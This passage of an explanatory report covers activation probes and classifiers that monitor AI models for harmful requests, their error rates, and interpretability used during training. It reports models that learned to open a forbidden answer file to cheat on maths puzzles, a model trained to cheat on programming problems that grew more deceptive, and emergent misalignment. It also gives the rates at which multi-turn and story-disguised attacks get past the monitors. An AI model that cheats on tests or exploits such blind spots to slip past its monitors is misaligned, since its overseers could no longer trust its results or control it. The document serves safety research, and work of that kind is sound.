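Averaging a probe's token scores works badly when a short harmful request is hidden in a long prompt. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 8 each and the other 990 tokens score −1. The average is −0.91, so the probe does not flag the prompt. Taking the highest score would catch the request, but it would also flag any prompt in which a single harmless token scored 8. A third option is to average each run of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. The harmful request then still scores 8, while a run with one harmless token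 at 8 and nine at −1 scores only −0.1.

Kramár and colleagues tested versions of all three on prompts that contained whole collections of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
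| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The second and third probes also pass the activations through a small neural network, so the comparison is slightly less clean than the example. Both were trained only on short prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Other attacks were harder to detect. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe also flagged 6.7% of legitimate questions about computer security, such as how a past break-in had worked. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the field is a long way from resisting determined attackers in this area.

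A cascade can combine a probe with a language model. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and passes the rest to the language model to judge. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Google has since added probes to public versions of Gemini to guard against cyberattacks. The error rates above come from test sets, so the live probes may do better or worse.

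### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic developed a cascade of classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from every layer while Claude writes its answer, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

This makes training harder. Each training conversation has a single label, "harmful" or "harmless", but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If two conversations share the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

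1. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm by itself.
2. They gave each position in the conversation a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged score there.

If the averaged score is −3 at one position and 3 at another, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat an innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm also gets a large weight. This is appropriate because a single alarm can block the rest of an answer.

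The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a classifier made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The two made different mistakes, so they did better together than either did alone.

The final system has two stages. The probe checks every exchange, and if its score is high enough, the Haiku classifier checks the exchange too. The system then combines the scores:

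final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 give −0.7, so the classifier can overrule the probe.

Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system's decisions are recorded but do not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage for another check, and the system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

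Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% in an earlier paper on Anthropic's classifiers. But in their own figures for production traffic, the previous generation's rate was 0.073%, and the rate for a two-stage system without a probe was 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit was therefore the reduction in computing. The two-stage system without it needed 27.8% as much computing as the previous generation, and the new system needed 3.5%.

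The evidence that the new system also stops more attacks is weaker. People spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none. No attack on the new system got answers to all eight of the test's target questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

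### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of harmless ones, and one session in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 94 of them. It also flags 8.7% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 8,691. Only about 1% of the 8,785 flagged sessions are bad.

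The general formula is

share of flagged sessions that are bad = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of all sessions that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on r. If one session in 20 were bad, 36% of the flagged sessions would be bad, with the same monitor.

Static analysers lost their users' trust with far fewer false alarms than this. If a person spent five minutes on each flagged session, the 8,785 sessions would take about 730 hours. An automatic second check can remove most of the false alarms before anyone has to look at them. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad sessions that reach it. Its value then depends on how many harmless ones it also flags:

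| Checks | Bad sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 94 | 8,691 | 1.1% |
| Second check flags 1% of the harmless sessions it sees | 85 | 87 | 49% |
| Second check flags 20% of the harmless sessions it sees | 85 | 1,738 | 4.6% |

A second check might flag only 1% of harmless sessions in general but 20% of those the first check wrongly flagged, because the same things cause errors in both. It therefore matters that Anthropic's probe and its Haiku classifier make different mistakes. Adding the second check also increases the number of bad sessions the system misses from 6 to 15.

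Designers can also reduce false alarms when they set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. A company that feared one successful attack more than thousands of annoyed users would choose a lower ratio.

### Whether monitors are routine practice

Monitors come closer than audits to meeting the four conditions. Linear probes have spread well beyond the researchers who first used them, and teams at two large companies have built them into systems for commercial models. In both designs the probe runs automatically, so nobody has to remember to use it, and its score determines what happens next, such as whether an exchange gets a second check or whether the user gets an answer. The probe is therefore similar to an automatic check that can block a software release.

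The companies know what the monitors cost, but the monitors' error rates on real traffic are only partly known. Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate is an upper limit on wrongful refusals, but it doesn't show how many of the refused requests were harmful. Someone could find that out by reviewing a sample.

Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example with one check, the monitor leaves 91,215 sessions unflagged, and 6 of them are bad. A reviewer who picked unflagged sessions at random would have to read about 15,000, on average, to find a bad one. Companies can instead test the monitor with attacks they have prepared, much as some of Coverity's customers planted bugs to test its analyser. This gives a miss rate for the kinds of attack the testers thought of, but real attackers have reason to try others.

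## Interpretability during training

Auditors and monitors examine models after training. Developers can also use interpretability while building a model to choose its training data, find the cause of a fault that training introduced, or change what the model learns. Choosing data and finding faults leave the training method unchanged. Changing what the model learns can make an interpretability measurement part of training, and developers may then be unable to rely on that measurement to check the model.

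### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's result on a test would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Doing this for real would take a new training run for every example. The estimate needs only the trained model:

change in test result ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the example in question, and ∇f is the gradient of the test result. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. At the end of training, the loss gradients of the individual examples cancel out. Continuing to train without one example would upset this balance and move the weights by about H⁻¹∇ℓ/n. Multiplying this shift by ∇f gives its effect on the test result.

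Suppose a model has one weight and predicts that number of hours for every delivery. It trains on deliveries that took 2, 4 and 9 hours, with half the squared error as the loss, so it predicts the average, 5. The test delivery took 3 hours. H is 1 and ∇f is 5 − 3 = 2. For the 9-hour delivery, ∇ℓ is 5 − 9 = −4, so removing that delivery from the training data should change the test loss by 2 × (−4) / 3 = −2.67.

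| Delivery removed | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | +2.00 | +4.13 |
| 4 hours | +0.67 | +1.13 |
| 9 hours | −2.67 | −2.00 |

The sizes are very inaccurate because removing a delivery takes out a third of the data, which is a big change. But the order is right, which is enough to show that the 9-hour delivery causes the harm.

Mislabelled training examples are an obvious target for interpretability tools. Heat maps were of little use for finding them, but Orgad and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Koh and Liang used influence functions to detect them and improved a model's accuracy.

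### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

Orgad and colleagues' example of a robot that needed only 33% of its training data comes from *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). The robots in that study learned by copying recorded demonstrations. A robot can copy well on average and still drop an object, so the training loss is a poor guide to which demonstrations help.

Agia and colleagues therefore ran the trained robot, scored each run 1 for success and −1 for failure, and estimated how much each demonstration had encouraged the actions in that run. If a demonstration had an influence of 2 on a successful run and 5 on a failed one, its score would be (2 − 5) / 2 = −1.5. They then removed the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or added new ones with high scores, and trained again.

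The 33% figure is for one simulated task, in which two robot arms move an object. A model trained on fewer than 100 of the 300 demonstrations succeeded more often than the published model, which was over ten times larger. This result came from combining the influence score with a second score that penalized erratic demonstrations. On another simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. On a third, about 15% of the data was enough.

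The plain influence score did better than the combined one on two of the three tasks with a real robot arm. In one, the robot had to take a book from a shelf. It had learned to pull the book out horizontally whenever the background was white, even with another book stacked on top. Removing the demonstrations that caused this raised its successes from 11 to 21 out of 25 runs. The combined score hardly helped, because it favoured the horizontal pulls, which varied less.

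Influence functions also outperformed a simpler method here. The simpler method picked demonstrations of higher quality, according to human labels, but the robots trained on them did no better and often did worse. The main drawback of influence functions is that scoring all the demonstrations took about as much computing as training the model. Agia and colleagues suggest scoring data with a small model and using the selection to train a larger one, which worked when they tried it on a general-purpose robot model.

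### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are a less resource-intensive way to flag data that could change a language model's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. Software uses the description to produce answers with and without the trait, then computes a direction from the activations for those answers, in the same way as for steering.

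To screen a dataset, a team can measure how far its answers lie along the direction for a trait, such as flattery, and compare them with the model's own answers. Suppose the model's answers average 0.4 and the dataset's average 1.1. Training on the dataset will probably make the model more flattering, so the team can read the highest-scoring answers and decide whether to drop them. The team doesn't need to train the model or compute a Hessian. But it has to think of the trait first, and a high score means only that an answer resembles flattery, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of training on that example.

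### Tracing misaligned answers to internal features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance had the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

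They then compared the model before and after this training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions and used a sparse autoencoder to measure how active each of 2.1 million features was.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers, without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
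4. They read texts that activated these ten features and labelled them.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues labelled "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The researchers tested whether the "toxic persona" feature causes misalignment. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the faulty models suppressed their misalignment.

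Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Making a malicious character more prominent is one way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. The written reasoning of some models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers included references to a "bad boy" persona.

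The feature might also serve as an early warning. Its activity had already risen when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first showed misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. It isn't certain that the warning at 5% was correct, because those models never failed the test. The warning was clearly correct in another case. A model trained to cheat on programming problems also scored 0%, but its "toxic persona" feature was more active, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

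Training the faulty model on fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, without any use of the features. Wang and colleagues also knew which dataset had caused the fault, had a reliable test for it, and could reproduce it at will. These conditions make ordinary debugging possible, and they call their case relatively straightforward. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 questions, the "toxic persona" feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. An engineer could have found them by reading labels, but would have needed a behavioural test to show that they mattered.

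Faults in commercial models can be much vaguer. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* notes that OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was "off" before the release, and argues that better tools could have traced this impression to a change inside the model and then to its cause in the training data. Nobody has shown that the tools would have worked in that case.

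### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

If developers know which concept they don't want a model to learn, they can try to stop it from learning the concept in the first place. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept's direction from the activations while the model trains:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

Here x is the list of activations and v is the concept's direction, with length 1. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1). Then x · v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and x′ is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activations have no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

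The model has to fit the training examples without that direction, so strengthening the concept along it can't reduce the loss. After training, developers stop removing the direction. In a case like OpenAI's, they might remove the "toxic persona" direction while the model trains on the car advice. The method depends on having the right direction. If the direction also carries something useful, removing it would make the intended lesson harder to learn.

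*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes how developers can add the persona vector for an unwanted trait during training, so that the model doesn't have to change its weights to produce the trait. They stop adding the vector when training ends.

Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that does something similar with words. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, so the bad answers follow from the instruction and training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents this as easier for practitioners because they only have to change the prompts. They don't need access to activations, a dictionary of features or a direction. However, the bad behaviour may return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction.

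### Goodfire's programme for designing models

Goodfire wants to make such choices an ordinary part of training, an approach it calls "intentional design". Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, gives the example of a text that solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate.

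Goodfire multiplied the gradient for this text by the directions of sparse autoencoder features to list the concepts that training would strengthen. The list included maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". Eventually, a developer would say "stop talking like a pirate", and software would keep the maths and discard the rest. Goodfire warns that just deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails in the end, because the model keeps learning the concept from the data. It says better algorithms exist but doesn't test one in the essay. It also concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as writing matching examples without pirate speech, and that its techniques so far handle relatively simple behaviours.

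Goodfire's claims go further than its published results. In the same month, the company announced $150 million of new investment, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. It also said there that it had used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report the experiment behind this claim, which used the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, in the preprint *Features as Rewards*.

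While the model wrote a long answer, one probe picked out factual claims and another estimated whether each was false. If a claim looked false, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored its retractions and corrections, and training rewarded the model for high scores. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of the reduction depended on leaving the probes attached after training:

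- 10 points came from the trained model alone.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the false claims that the model corrected or retracted.

With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model had about 31% fewer hallucinations, so training accounted for only part of the gain. The 58% reduction also required the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes could select the best one.

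The cost saving is easier to attribute to the probes. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches would have cost about $344,000. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become more cautious, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. However, Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final result, so any systematic mistakes it made could appear in both. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

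In November 2026, Goodfire presented a method that rewards a model for solving a task in the right way as well as for getting the right answer. Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a test in which models received maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe in the reward sharply reduced such cheating. It has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. It expects the signals to be clearer in larger models but has not tested this.

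### When a measurement becomes a target

The main objection to training on a probe is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. At Google, for example, the developers of a static analyser had to keep its share of "Not useful" clicks low. They could do this by improving the warnings, but hiding the button would also have worked, so a low share was weaker evidence of useful warnings than it would have been if nobody had been aiming for it.

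A hypothetical example shows what developers could lose by training against a check. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a fault, and a check catches 90% of the faulty models and never flags a sound one. If developers use the check only at the end and reject the 180 models it flags, 820 models pass, of which 20 (2.4%) are faulty. If they instead train each flagged model until it passes, and this fixes the fault in half of them, all 1,000 models pass, of which 110 (11%) are faulty.

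Training on the check reduced the number of faulty models from 200 to 110. But a pass is now much weaker evidence that a model is free of the fault, and developers can't use the check to tell how many models the training fixed. If they have no other way to find the fault, they may lose more than they gain.

Prasad and colleagues tried to limit the problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They also found that the probes chose corrections about as well when run on the trained model, though they acknowledge that this could change with more training. They could test their safeguard because web searches gave them a separate way to check the facts. Testing a safeguard would be much harder for a property with no outside check, such as a model's intentions.

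### Keeping some measurements for checking

Goodfire's reply is to use some interpretability tools for training and reserve others for testing, much as developers keep test examples out of the training data. The two jobs suit different tools, because a tool that runs at every training step must use little compute, while one that developers run once, before release, can be slow and thorough.

In the made-up case, a separate check that caught 80% of the remaining faulty models would leave 22 among 912 passes, bringing the faulty share back to 2.4%. If it shared the first check's weaknesses and caught only 20%, it would leave 88 among 978, or 9%. Goodfire acknowledges this limit in its essay, noting that the most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts and describing all the proposed solutions as "currently hypothetical".

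Developers would also have to avoid repeatedly changing the training until a model passed the reserved check, because this would slowly turn the check into a target as well. They could still use a failure to decide against releasing a model, or to start an investigation with other tools.

### What developers have reported for released models

Finding faults is the only one of the three uses that a company has reported for a released frontier model. Anthropic used interpretability this way when it compared a partly trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final version, and again when it monitored activations during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's study started from a released model, GPT-4o, but the researchers created the faults themselves.

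Published work on influence functions, CAFT and probes as rewards used robots, smaller models, or models trained for an experiment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that companies don't commonly add a trait's direction during training when they prepare models for release. Developers do already use inoculation prompting for frontier models, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Some companies may also use the other methods, since they don't publish everything they do in training.
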